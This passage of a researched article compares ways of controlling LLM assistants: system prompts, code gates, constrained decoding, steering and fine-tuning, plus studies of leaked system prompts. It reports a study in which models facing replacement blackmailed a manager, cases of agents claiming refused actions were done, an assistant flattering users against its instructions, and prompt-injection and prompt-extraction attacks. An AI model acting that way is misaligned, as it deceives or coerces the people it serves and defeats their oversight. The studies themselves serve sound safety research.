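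Some instructions from developers shouldn't prevail. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, exempts certain harmful instructions from the general duty to obey users and developers. Suppose the shop told its assistant to deny a known fire risk in a kettle. A simple test of whether the developer's instruction prevails would fail a model for warning customers instead of lying to them.

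Function output doesn't always deserve the lowest rank. When issue_refund returns "Refused: order is older than 30 days", the assistant should accept this over the customer's demand. McCauley and colleagues explain such cases by delegation: the system's policy can give a particular function the authority to decide, but a claim to that authority in a document doesn't grant it. Context can also turn the same text from information into a request. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking for a product's release date. The assistant only has to report the question if the user wants a summary of new emails, but if the user wants the emails answered, the question becomes a request that may conflict with a confidentiality rule.

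The available tests mostly avoid conflicts that have no clear right answer. OpenAI restricted its training set to conflicts that a program can grade, partly because others can be subjective and a judge can grade them wrongly. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a forum post about the 2025 version, argues that the right answer in the document's examples is usually obvious and that they don't clarify borderline cases. A customer with a 32-day-old toaster, for example, might say that an employee promised a refund by phone last week. The system prompt rules out the refund, but the promise may be real, so the best answer is probably to pass the case to a person. A test that allows only "refund" and "decline" excludes that answer, so the shop would have to add it to its own tests.

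## Prompts compared with checks in code, steering and retraining

Most of the experiments so far scored single answers. A refund takes a whole conversation with several questions and function calls, and one mistake can spoil the result. It therefore makes sense to use tests that run the whole task when comparing prompting with other ways of controlling a model.

### τ-bench and pass^k

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a family of such tests that dates from June 2024. In each task a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a changed flight. The assistant has a written company policy in its system prompt, plus functions that read and change a database. At the end a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. A friendly conversation scores nothing if the wrong booking has changed.

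*MUA-RL* (2025) lists 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, each written so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. τ²-bench, from June 2025, added 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also call functions, as when a helpline talks someone through a repair.

The tests have a measure for reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If p is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, then

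pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

Suppose half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time. The mean success rate is 0.90, but

pass^8 = ½ · 1⁸ + ½ · 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.58

If every task succeeded 90% of the time, the mean would still be 0.90 but pass^8 would be only 0.43. So pass^k can't be worked out from the mean alone. (Programmers often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.)

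Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in three of four runs, its estimated pass^2 is 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs contain only successes. Its estimated pass^4 is zero.

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, ran newer models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench with nothing but the policy in the prompt. These are their pass^4 scores:

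| Model | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks that call for a refusal | 26 tasks that call for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

The models fairly consistently refused requests that the policy forbids. They did much worse at making permitted changes, which often require them to look something up, offer insurance and get an explicit yes first.

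Some of these failures may come from errors in the test. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks leaves out 24 of the 50 because of known problems. Some answer keys were wrong or required a cancellation that the policy forbids, and some tasks were ambiguous or referred to dates in the past. On the other 26 tasks, the best of 13 agents reached 83.1%. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard also dropped an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, because test tasks had leaked into them. In its March 2026 announcement *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra, the company behind the tests, reports corrections to all the older domains after outside audits.

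The same release added a harder domain, in which a bank's assistant has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. By May 2026 the best single-attempt score had risen to 37.4%, according to Barres, one of the researchers behind τ²-bench. Both results predate the GPT-6 models.

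An assistant can also break the rules and still reach the correct final state. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran a Gemma model with 26 billion weights on the retail tasks and checked every change it made against the policy. Of the 239 conversations that the test counted as successes, 52 contained a violation. Most of the violations were second changes that relied on the customer's "yes" to an earlier one. The shop's own rule also leaves unclear whether one confirmation can cover two refunds.

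### How much the policy text does by itself

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding a policy to the prompt. Users asked Claude Sonnet 5 for things that a policy forbade, though the function needed was always permitted. For example, a transfer might be allowed only up to 500 dollars. As with the shop's age limit, the violation lies in the details of the call.

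The model made a forbidden call in 98.5% of these cases without the policy in its prompt and in 14.8% with it, so adding the policy prevented about 85% of the violations. It also led the model to refuse 8.8% of legitimate requests.

The alternatives to prompting mostly address that remaining 15%. Nearly all the experiments below keep the policy in the prompt and add something to it.

### Constrained decoding

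Constrained decoding works on the model's probabilities just before a program picks the next token. A grammar describes the required format, and a second program uses it to work out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It builds a mask m, which is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, and the new probabilities are

P′(x) = m(x) · P(x) / Σ m(y) · P(y)

A forbidden token has a probability of exactly zero, so the output is certain to follow the format unless it's cut off early. No prompt can guarantee this. In tests by Dong and colleagues, even strong models didn't reliably produce JSON when asked for it. Scotti and colleagues consider grammars particularly helpful for rare formats, where a description in the prompt isn't enough.

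The mask doesn't check whether the output is true or sensible. Suppose the shop's software requires the model to fill in a "decision" field with either "refund" or "decline", and the customer with the 32-day-old toaster and the promise by phone writes in. Without the mask, the model would give a probability of 0.60 to "escalate", 0.25 to "refund" and 0.15 to "decline". The mask removes "escalate", which raises the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. The output is now always in the right format but always wrong, because the right answer is "escalate". The shop has to include it in the list of permitted values.

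A list of permitted values can restrict content as well as format. If the shop's software limits order_id to the customer's own order numbers, the model can't name anyone else's order. It can still name the wrong one of the customer's orders or request a refund without confirmation.

Researchers have disagreed about whether such constraints make models reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models did worse on reasoning problems when they had to answer in a strict format. One cause was that, on one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. The company .txt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the prompts in the comparison were not equivalent. With better matched prompts, it found that constrained output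 did at least as well.

.txt has a commercial interest in the result, and all the models are old. But the two findings are consistent if the harm comes mainly from the model having no chance to reason before it answers. A developer can avoid that by putting the reasoning field first, or by constraining only the function call at the end.

### Checks in code

The strongest way to enforce a rule about what the assistant may do is to use a program that blocks the model's forbidden calls before they reach the functions. Yu, Kim and Choi built such a system, NOMOS, from the written policy. A language model drafts the rules once, in advance, and other programs test and repair them. During a conversation, the program checks each call without using a model. It compares the call with facts from function results and the customer's messages, and never relies on the assistant's claims. Each decision takes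 microseconds.

They compared the Gemma model with and without the gate. The policy was in the prompt both times, and a separate, hand-written set of rules counted the violations:

| | Prompt only | Prompt and gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: share of changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline: pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| Retail: share of changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
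| Retail: pass^1 | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Retail: pass^4 | 24.6% | 22.8% |

The gain in airline pass^4 is statistically significant, but the differences in pass^1 and in retail success could be due to chance. Blocking helped on the airline tasks because a forbidden change usually ruins the final state, while a model whose change is blocked can still try something else. The assistant also made far fewer changes there, 116 instead of 353.

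If the confirmation rule is read as letting one "yes" cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. The gate still reduces them, to 2.6% and 5.3%.

Of the 40 violations that got through in retail, 21 broke two clauses that the gate had no rule for, and a gate can enforce only the rules that a person or program has written into it. One of those clauses covers which card a refund may go to.

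Turning a policy into code also creates new errors. In the raw drafts, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every function until the customer was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication. Another draft rule required the customer's approval before the assistant could look up a flight. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% for the shop because of such structural faults. One rule from a development test passed these checks but would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful conversations. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying old conversations, which the kitchenware shop could also do before it switches on a new check.

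### A check with a proof

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, went further and wrote the policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Their gate allows a call only if

- at least one permission covers it
- every requirement that applies is met
- no prohibition applies
- none of these checks ended in an error

Because of the last condition, missing data always leads to a refusal. The team proved that the program's decisions always agree with the formal policy. They then ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, on the τ²-bench tasks. Without the gate, the models carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they carried out none.

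This is far fewer violations than Yu and colleagues counted. The two teams used different models and encoded different parts of the policies, so neither figure is a general violation rate for prompted assistants.

The content of the gate's refusal message affects the rest of the conversation. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 68.9% when the message included only a notice that the call had not been executed. When the message also included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without the gate. The shop's function already includes the broken rule in its refusals.

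Lean could also search for a permitted call close to the refused one. The team tried this afterwards on 252 refusals caused by wrong arguments and found a permitted alternative for 88. In 64 cases, the alternative was to send a refund to the original payment method.

The proof covers the step from the formal policy to the decision. It doesn't cover mistakes in translating the company's policy into Lean, or in deciding whether a customer's message counts as a confirmation. The shop avoids the second problem by using a confirmation button.

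The gate also doesn't control what the assistant writes. In another test, attackers tried to make customer service and travel assistants write replies that were themselves harmful. These attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without the gate and 30.2% with it.

### When a check blocks too much

A check in code can reduce rule violations by blocking actions that ordinary tasks also need. When Sankar and colleagues let the assistants read data but not change it in the attack tests, the success rate of attacks by the user fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

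Yu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem with prompt injection. In a simulated bank, a gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. Injected instructions succeeded in 46.5% of cases without the gate. With it, no injected payment reached the attacker's account, though in 8 of 288 cases the assistant sent one to someone the user had paid before, which the gate permits. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, partly because the gate also blocked a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. In other simulated workplaces, where much of the legitimate work looks just like the attack, the gate lowered success by up to 76 points.

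Adding checks in code can do more harm to models that already perform well. Kang and colleagues added ready-made code checks from an earlier system, ToolGuard, to their three prompted models. GPT 5.4's pass^4 on the airline tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.52, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.72 to 0.58. Sonnet had already refused nearly everything it should, so the checks mostly interfered with permitted changes. The checks received only the arguments of each call, which don't show whether the customer has agreed.

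Kang and colleagues therefore used a second language model as the check. Before each change, it reads the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation, then either allows the call or explains what is missing. With this check, pass^4 rose to 0.58 for GPT 5.4, 0.78 for Sonnet and 0.60 for Gemini, a gain of three to six tasks out of 50. Several of the gains are not significant for individual models, but the combined result is.

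The conversation was essential. When the researchers removed it from a simpler version of the check, all 104 attempts at a task that needed a change failed.

The second model is controlled by a prompt too, so it can't guarantee anything. It also slows the assistant down. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this method, conversations took 74% longer on average. The shop could check the age limit in code, since that only takes arithmetic, and use a model for questions such as whether the customer has understood what will be refunded.

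### Showing, telling and enforcing

An easy option between a general rule in the prompt and a gate is for the shop's software to work out what the rule means for the current customer and write the conclusion into the prompt, for example "Order 4417 is within the limit. The customer has not confirmed. Ask for confirmation."

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared these options directly. An assistant had to manage a project of ten steps over 44 messages, while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again. A conversation counted as a success only if the assistant carried out each step when it was due and never repeated one without being told to. Every version had the rules in its prompt. The results are for the model Qwen3-235B, with 128 conversations for each percentage:

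| What the assistant received in addition | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist of all the steps | 55% | 80% |
| One line that said what to do now | 84% | 88% |
| The same line, plus a gate | 98% | 95% |

An accurate checklist helped surprisingly little. Without reasoning, the model sometimes repeated a step that the checklist marked as done. A direct instruction worked much better and a gate better still, but reasoning removed most of the difference between the methods.

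The instruction and the gate both depend on a program that identifies which step the user means. When another model reworded the users' requests, the program still identified almost 98% of them correctly. But success fell from 92% to 58% with the instruction and from 100% to 78% with the gate, because errors add up over 44 messages and the assistant follows a wrong instruction as readily as a right one.

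Zhang and colleagues also tried their gate on the airline tasks, where it raised Qwen3-235B's pass^1 from 0.39 to 0.54. It made no difference for a smaller Qwen model that rarely attempted a forbidden change. On a different test, in which the assistant had to notice from ordinary text that something was due, one version of the gate lowered the smaller model's success from 63% to 55% because it misread the text and refused correct actions. The shop's 30-day limit avoids this problem because the order date is in the database, but a rule such as "refund only if the fault is serious" could run into it.

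The gate at first reported a refusal only in the next round, and in 70 of 86 refusals the smaller model's reply read as if the work had been done. When the gate reported the refusal before the reply went out, this happened in none of 89 cases. In a shop with a check in its refund function, late reporting could lead the assistant to tell a customer that a refund is on its way after the check has refused it.

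The software can also prevent the call by leaving the function out of the prompt until its conditions are met, as Babu and Iyer's filter did. They warn that the filter will hide a function the assistant needs if the function's record includes an unnecessary condition.

### Steering

Activation steering is the method with which Balp-Straffon and colleagues made Llama follow the system prompt more often. It adds a direction v to the model's internal values at one of the layers:

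h′ = h + α · v

Here h stands for the internal values at a token and α for the steering strength. Steering has no effect if α is too small and makes the text incoherent if α is too large.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting in *AxBench*. They had two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, work various concepts into their answers. Another model judged whether each answer included the concept, did what the user asked and was fluent. Prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second.

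A later paper from the same group, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), partly reversed this. A new way of training the vectors brought steering much closer to prompting at adding a concept. When the aim was to keep a concept out, steering kept working when users tried to override it in ways that defeated a written instruction. This makes sense because a user can contradict an instruction in the prompt but has no access to the vector.

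So far steering has worked best on simple properties of a text or on a single choice, such as whether to call a function, which Gong and colleagues switched on and off with a vector. Nobody in these experiments turned a condition like "Refund up to 30 days, after confirmation" into a vector. Even if someone did, a shop that rents its model couldn't add the vector.

### Automatic prompt search and reinforcement learning

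A developer with a set of test cases can improve the prompt automatically or train the model on the same cases. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *GEPA*, named after their method of prompt search. GEPA works in a loop:

1. Run the current prompt on a few cases and record what happened, including any error messages.
2. Have a language model read the record and rewrite the prompt.
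3. Keep the new prompt if it does better on those cases.
4. Choose the next prompt to improve from a pool in which each one is the best so far on at least one case.

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question several times and changes the weights to favour the higher-scoring answers. GEPA did up to 20% better than GRPO and used up to 35 times fewer trial runs. A likely reason is that an error message in words contains far more information than a single score.

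This doesn't show that prompts beat training in general, because with a larger budget, training can keep improving a model after rewording has stopped helping. But a team with a few hundred labelled conversations has good reason to try prompt search first, and should then measure the result on new cases.

Shang and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-14B as a guard that checks another model's calls, first with a prompt alone and then after ten rounds of fine-tuning on new examples. Fine-tuning cut the share of cases in which a forbidden call got through from 19.6% to 8.2%, but raised the share of legitimate cases with a wrongly blocked call from 3.6% to 7.5%. Even so, the trained guard did better on both measures than Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its own prompt. The test cases came from simulated workplaces not used in training, but the types of rule were the same, so a shop with an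 unusual policy might not get results this good.

### Explicit prohibitions and changes of character

Breaking a refund limit is a minor violation that gains the model nothing. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested models whose context gave them a strong reason to do harm. They gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the messages that it is about to be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Models from every company resorted to blackmail or similar acts in at least some cases.

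The team then added explicit prohibitions to the prompt, such as instructions not to endanger human safety and not to use personal information as leverage. Harmful acts became much less frequent but did not stop. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and all the models are now old. Still, the models did not reliably follow short, clear rules about serious matters, even though the prompt had no long list of other rules.

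Further training can do better here. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas then dropped to roughly zero, although giving advice is quite unlike acting in such a situation. When the team instead trained models on cases that resembled the test, they did better on the test but not in separate audits.

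Lindsey, who works on interpretability at the same company, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found one type of training that carried over to new situations and another that didn't. Nobody can yet tell in advance which type a given set of examples will be. A shop that fine-tunes a model on 500 refund disputes has probably chosen the type that doesn't carry over, so it would have to test the model on other complaints before relying on it there.

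### Guarantees, costs and speed

For the shop, the methods compare roughly as follows. The times are estimates for a small company and leave out testing.

| Method | What it can guarantee | Main cost | Time to change a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | nothing | extra tokens in every request | minutes |
| Constrained decoding | the format, and values from a fixed list | poorer reasoning if the answer has to come first | minutes |
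| Check in code | no call that breaks a rule in the code, if every call goes through the check and its data are right | programming, and wrongly refused requests | hours to days |
| Second model as a check | nothing | another model request before each change | minutes |
| Steering | nothing | access to the model's internal values | days, for a new vector |
| Fine-tuning | nothing | examples, training and a separate model to maintain | days to weeks |

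If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, it needs to change the prompt and the code on the same day. If it changes only the code, the assistant will keep offering refunds that the function refuses. If it changes only the prompt, most customers will hear about the new limit, but a persistent one may still get a refund on day 20. A model fine-tuned on last year's conversations would also have learned the old limit from hundreds of examples, and might keep applying it despite the new sentence in the prompt.

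## The system prompts of deployed assistants and the people who write them

The kitchenware shop's system prompt has fewer than 100 words, and researchers wrote most of the other prompts in these experiments for a single test. Commercial products often use much longer prompts, and most companies keep them secret. Outsiders know them mainly from leaks, for example when a user gets an assistant to repeat its instructions.

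### What the leaked prompts contain

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, merged four public collections of system prompts in June and July 2026. This gave them 407 files from 62 companies, or 370 without near-duplicates. Anthropic had published 31 of the files, and the other 376 were leaks or reconstructions. The largest groups were 155 prompts for chat assistants, 108 for coding agents and 99 for narrow purposes, such as an assistant's voice mode.

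A simple program split the prompts into blocks of about a paragraph and assigned each block to the subject whose typical words it contained most:

| Subject | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Functions and procedures | 58.0% |
| Format and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Protection against injected instructions | 0.2% |
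| Other | 11.7% |

Patsakis and colleagues also counted 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "IMPORTANT". Of these, 639 concerned using functions, 478 editing files and code, 468 the format of answers, and only 56 harmful content. The researchers conclude that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of the company's values.

Suppliers train their models in advance to refuse dangerous requests, but a model can't learn in training how one particular product's functions work, so the developer has to explain them in the prompt. The 11 to 1 ratio therefore doesn't show that companies care little about harm. The capitals may not help, since a more authoritative style made almost no difference to Llama in the experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues.

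The percentages are rough. Patsakis and colleagues checked 48 blocks with a second automatic method, without human readers, and found that the program had classified 35 correctly, including four of six on functions and four of six on safety. Even if a third of the words in the first row belonged elsewhere, functions and procedures would still make up almost 40% of the text. A more serious problem is that nobody can verify whether the leaked texts are complete or genuine, and 341 of the 407 files had no near-duplicate in the collections to compare them with. The study also compares only texts, so it can't show how their wording affects an assistant's behaviour, where a single sentence about refunds may matter more than ten pages on how to search the web.

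Protection against prompt injection was limited. In a subset of the longest prompts, 35 of the 62 companies used at least one defence, but most of those 35 only instructed the model not to reveal its prompt. Most of these prompts are in the collection because they leaked, so that instruction evidently isn't very effective.

### What companies publish

Anthropic is the main exception to the secrecy. Its public archive, *System Prompts*, has 29 entries for 17 models, dated from July 2024 to July 2026. The prompts apply to Claude's website and phone apps but not to the API, so a business that uses Claude through the API has to write its own.

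The published text is also only a small part of what the model apparently receives. Patsakis and colleagues matched five published Claude prompts with leaked versions for the same models:

| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share on functions and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives about 1,800 words on safety in the leaked versions, compared with about 1,060 in the published ones. Safety takes up a smaller share of the leaked versions because they add about 17,000 words, mostly on functions and procedures. Part of the difference probably comes from the function descriptions, which leaks also capture.

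In four of the five pairs, 76% to 94% of the published text's five-word sequences also appear in the leaked version, which suggests that those leaks are largely genuine. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure is only 38%. The comparison covers a single company, so it is weak evidence about leaks from others.

In their four collections, Patsakis and colleagues found no comparable dated archive from any other company. xAI published prompts for its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after a harmful change to one of them. Developers of open-source programs, such as the coding agent RooCode, publish their prompts with the code. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but that document isn't ChatGPT's system prompt.

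Developers also copy public prompts. RooCode began as a copy of another open-source agent, Cline, and 54% of the five-word sequences in its prompt also appear in Cline's. For CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, the figure is 50%, and the sentence that introduces the assistant differs only in the name. Developers may copy a rule that was written for a different model, and in the experiments, formats that suited one model often didn't suit another.

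### One rule in two versions

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared that prompt, taken from one of the leak collections, with the Claude Fable 5 prompt. The rule on bullet points had changed a good deal. The older prompt allowed lists only if the user asked for them or they were essential for clarity, and it required reports and explanations to be in prose without bullets.

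Breunig thinks this rule partly explains why Fable 5 wrote badly. The model still organized its answers as short, separate points but packed them into dense paragraphs. The newer version allows lists wherever they make an answer clearer. It bans formatting only in friendly, personal or emotional conversations, and includes the reason, which is that formatting makes them feel more formal.

This is one reader's explanation, and Breunig didn't test Fable 5 without the old rule. But the rule plausibly changed the visible feature its writer objected to without changing the habit behind it. In the same way, a shop that forbids its assistant to say "unfortunately" might get equally gloomy refusals in other words.

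The 5.1 prompt also contains a new instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls it a hot fix, a quick repair for a habit that training had failed to remove. He traced nine rules of this kind through the prompts of Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, including rules against emojis, lists and the word "honestly". Some disappeared and later came back. According to Breunig, the company trains the next model to behave as the rule requires and then deletes the rule, but sometimes the old habit returns.

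Parts of a prompt can get longer even as models improve. The older prompt instructed Claude to make one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one replaced this with a single sentence instructing Claude to make as many calls as the answer needs and no more. But the definition of sensitive financial details got longer, and now specifies, for instance, that Claude may store what someone pays in rent but not what they have saved so far.

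Anthropic also deleted a paragraph that told Claude not to encourage over-reliance or ask people to keep talking. The company may have trained the model to behave this way without the instruction, or it may have changed its mind about what it wanted. Readers can't tell from a missing rule whether the company has dropped the aim behind it.

### Keeping a prompt up to date

Prompts change a lot even when a company publishes them carefully. Across 12 published releases of the prompt for Claude's Sonnet models, Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed each time. For the Opus models, the average was 1,424 words over nine releases. A series of leaked Claude prompts changed more than ten times as much per step, but the researchers warn that this probably reflects the quality of the leaks more than the product.

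Dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names can go out of date even if nobody edits the prompt. Patsakis and colleagues found 922 of them in the 34,900-word prompt for Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Of these, 753 were mentions of just 15 different model names. In the shop's prompt, an example would be "Delivery is free until the end of November", which somebody has to remember to delete in December. It's safer to have the software fill in such facts for each conversation, as it already does with the order number.

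Other rules begin to conflict as a prompt grows. The researchers found language favouring both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 files. In 116 files they found both a ban on lists and a requirement for lists, tables or similar formatting, and in 85 they found instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. The search only looked for certain words, so many of these pairs may apply to different situations. For example, "be brief" and "explain a refusal fully" are compatible if the prompt specifies when each applies.

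*Designing Tealc's system prompt*, a developer's diary about the assistant Tealc, describes the rewriting of a prompt that had grown to 715 lines, mostly in capitals, as the assistant gained features. By April 2026 some of its rules conflicted, and any change could clash with something written six months earlier. In the rewrite, priorities and preferences went into a block of about 820 tokens that the software loads at the start of each chat. Detailed instructions went into six files that it loads only when a task needs them, so the model has fewer rules to handle at once.

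Separate files also need maintenance. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, studied 238 instruction files of this type, known as agent skills, from popular software projects. They drew up a list of 26 flaws from 29 web sources of advice on writing these files, then checked for them with a program that used a language model to judge 21 of the flaws. More than 99% of the files had at least one flaw, and flaws rarely disappeared in later versions.

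The 99% figure is less alarming than it looks because the study checks for 26 possible flaws. If each occurred independently in about 16% of files, 99% of files would have at least one. The study also defines a flaw as a departure from common advice, so it doesn't show how often flaws cause agents to fail. The finding that developers seldom remove flaws is more useful, because it suggests that they add to these files more readily than they clean them up.

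Since a new model may respond differently to the same prompt, the shop should keep its test set of old customer messages and add any cases the assistant got wrong with earlier versions of the prompt. It should run the whole set whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a function description, and store the results with the exact prompt, function descriptions and model version. Otherwise, if refund errors begin in March, nobody will be able to tell whether the new model or a sentence about gift cards added to the prompt in February caused them.

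### How developers write and check prompts

The best evidence on what developers do comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They studied agents, meaning systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps, usually with functions. From April to November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users, 14 in full operation and six in trials. They also ran an online survey, which they advertised at events in Berkeley and elsewhere, in an online course and on social networks. It received 306 valid answers, and the main results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in operation or on trial. People could skip any question, so the number of answers varies:

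| Practice | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model without further training | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
| Writing prompts by hand, with or without a model's help | 79% | 53 survey answers |
| Using a program to optimise the prompt | 9% | 53 survey answers |
| Having people check the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Having another model check it | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Checking it against fixed rules | 42% | 31 survey answers |
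| Working without a set of test tasks | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |

The 20 teams weren't a random sample, because the researchers started with their own professional contacts and many companies don't allow such interviews. Even in a random sample of this size, 14 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 46% to 88%. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates.

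The 70% refers to teams that leave the model's weights unchanged, which doesn't mean that they rely on prompts alone. The interviewed teams also restricted their agents in other ways, for example by letting them read data but not change it, testing the agents' changes in a separate system first, or requiring a person's approval for important steps. In the survey, 68% of systems carried out at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These developers apparently don't trust written instructions alone to control an agent.

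Teams avoided further training partly because they would have to repeat it whenever the supplier replaced the model. A new model can also break a prompt, and one team kept old models running for this reason. But rewording a prompt usually takes less work than retraining. Only one of the 20 teams had tried automatic prompt search, although methods such as GEPA do well in experiments. The others preferred methods they could understand and change quickly.

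The kitchenware shop can't simply copy these teams, because its customers receive the assistant's replies directly. Just over half of the systems in the survey served a company's own employees, who can spot a mistake and often know the right answer. A shop customer who hears that the refund limit is 60 days has no reason to object. The shop therefore depends more on tests before release, which 15 of the 20 teams went without.

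About half of the deployed agents in the survey used prompts of under 500 tokens, while the leaked chat prompts collected by Patsakis and colleagues averaged 5,630 words. Leaks come mostly from well-known products, so they don't represent the average company's assistant. In the interviews, agents with long prompts typically dealt with outside customers and needed many restrictions, so the shop's prompt will probably grow.

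### What researchers expect of system prompts

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed what researchers claim that system prompts can do. Starting from 923 records from 2022 to 2025, they selected 287 papers, collected statements about the purpose or effect of such instructions, and sorted these under eight goals. For each goal they found both supportive and critical claims:

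| Goal | Supportive claims | Critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with someone's values | stated values reduce unsafe answers | models follow built-in values more reliably than a user's own |
| Accessibility | anyone can change behaviour by editing text | the effect is hard to predict, so people resort to trial and error |
| Adaptability | one model can serve many fields and roles | models lose track of rules in long texts, and personas have erratic effects |
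| Performance | specific instructions raise accuracy | fine-tuning can do better, and long prompts cost time and money |
| Stability | ranking instructions keeps behaviour consistent | behaviour drifts over several rounds |
| Security | defensive instructions block some attacks | attackers can extract prompts or write harmful ones |
| Good methods of writing prompts | repeated testing and automatic search improve them | generated prompts can drift from the intended meaning |
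| Auditability | outsiders can read and document the text | secrecy and frequent changes hide which version was in use |

The review collects claims without measuring effects, so a statement about a weak model from 2023 appears beside one about a much better model from 2025. Many of the contradictions may come from differences in models and tasks. But they make it hard to defend the general claim that system prompts control behaviour, and Neumann and colleagues argue that some policymakers assume this.

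Neumann and colleagues give the example of a US executive order from July 2025, which bars federal agencies from buying language models that don't meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A supplier may use its system prompt, among other documents, as evidence of neutrality. Neumann and colleagues object that neither the order nor the later guidance on it specifies how to test whether the model behaves as the prompt requires. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, goes further by asking that evaluators of the most advanced models receive the system prompt along with other material. But it doesn't require a record of changes to the prompt or a new evaluation after a change. Neumann and colleagues warn that such rules could give policymakers a "false sense of control".

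An inspector who reads only an assistant's prompt could miss how it behaves in practice, as a study of one assistant shows. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Harari (2026) examined all 17,930 turns of conversations in which GPT-4o, now an old model, helped people reflect on their careers. The assistant followed rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. Its prompt also told it not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its turns. It was also supposed to challenge them gently, but it almost never did.

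The conversations came from a randomised trial in which people who used the assistant ended up less committed to their plans, and more doubtful, than people who answered the same questions in a written survey. Survey respondents gave each decision once, whereas the assistant asked again when someone hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up most doubtful. This doesn't prove that the pressing caused the doubt, because people who were already doubtful would have hesitated more and so been pressed more. The more practical lesson for developers is to replace vague rules such as "do not flatter" with checkable ones such as "do not begin a reply with praise".

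### A lean that users don't notice

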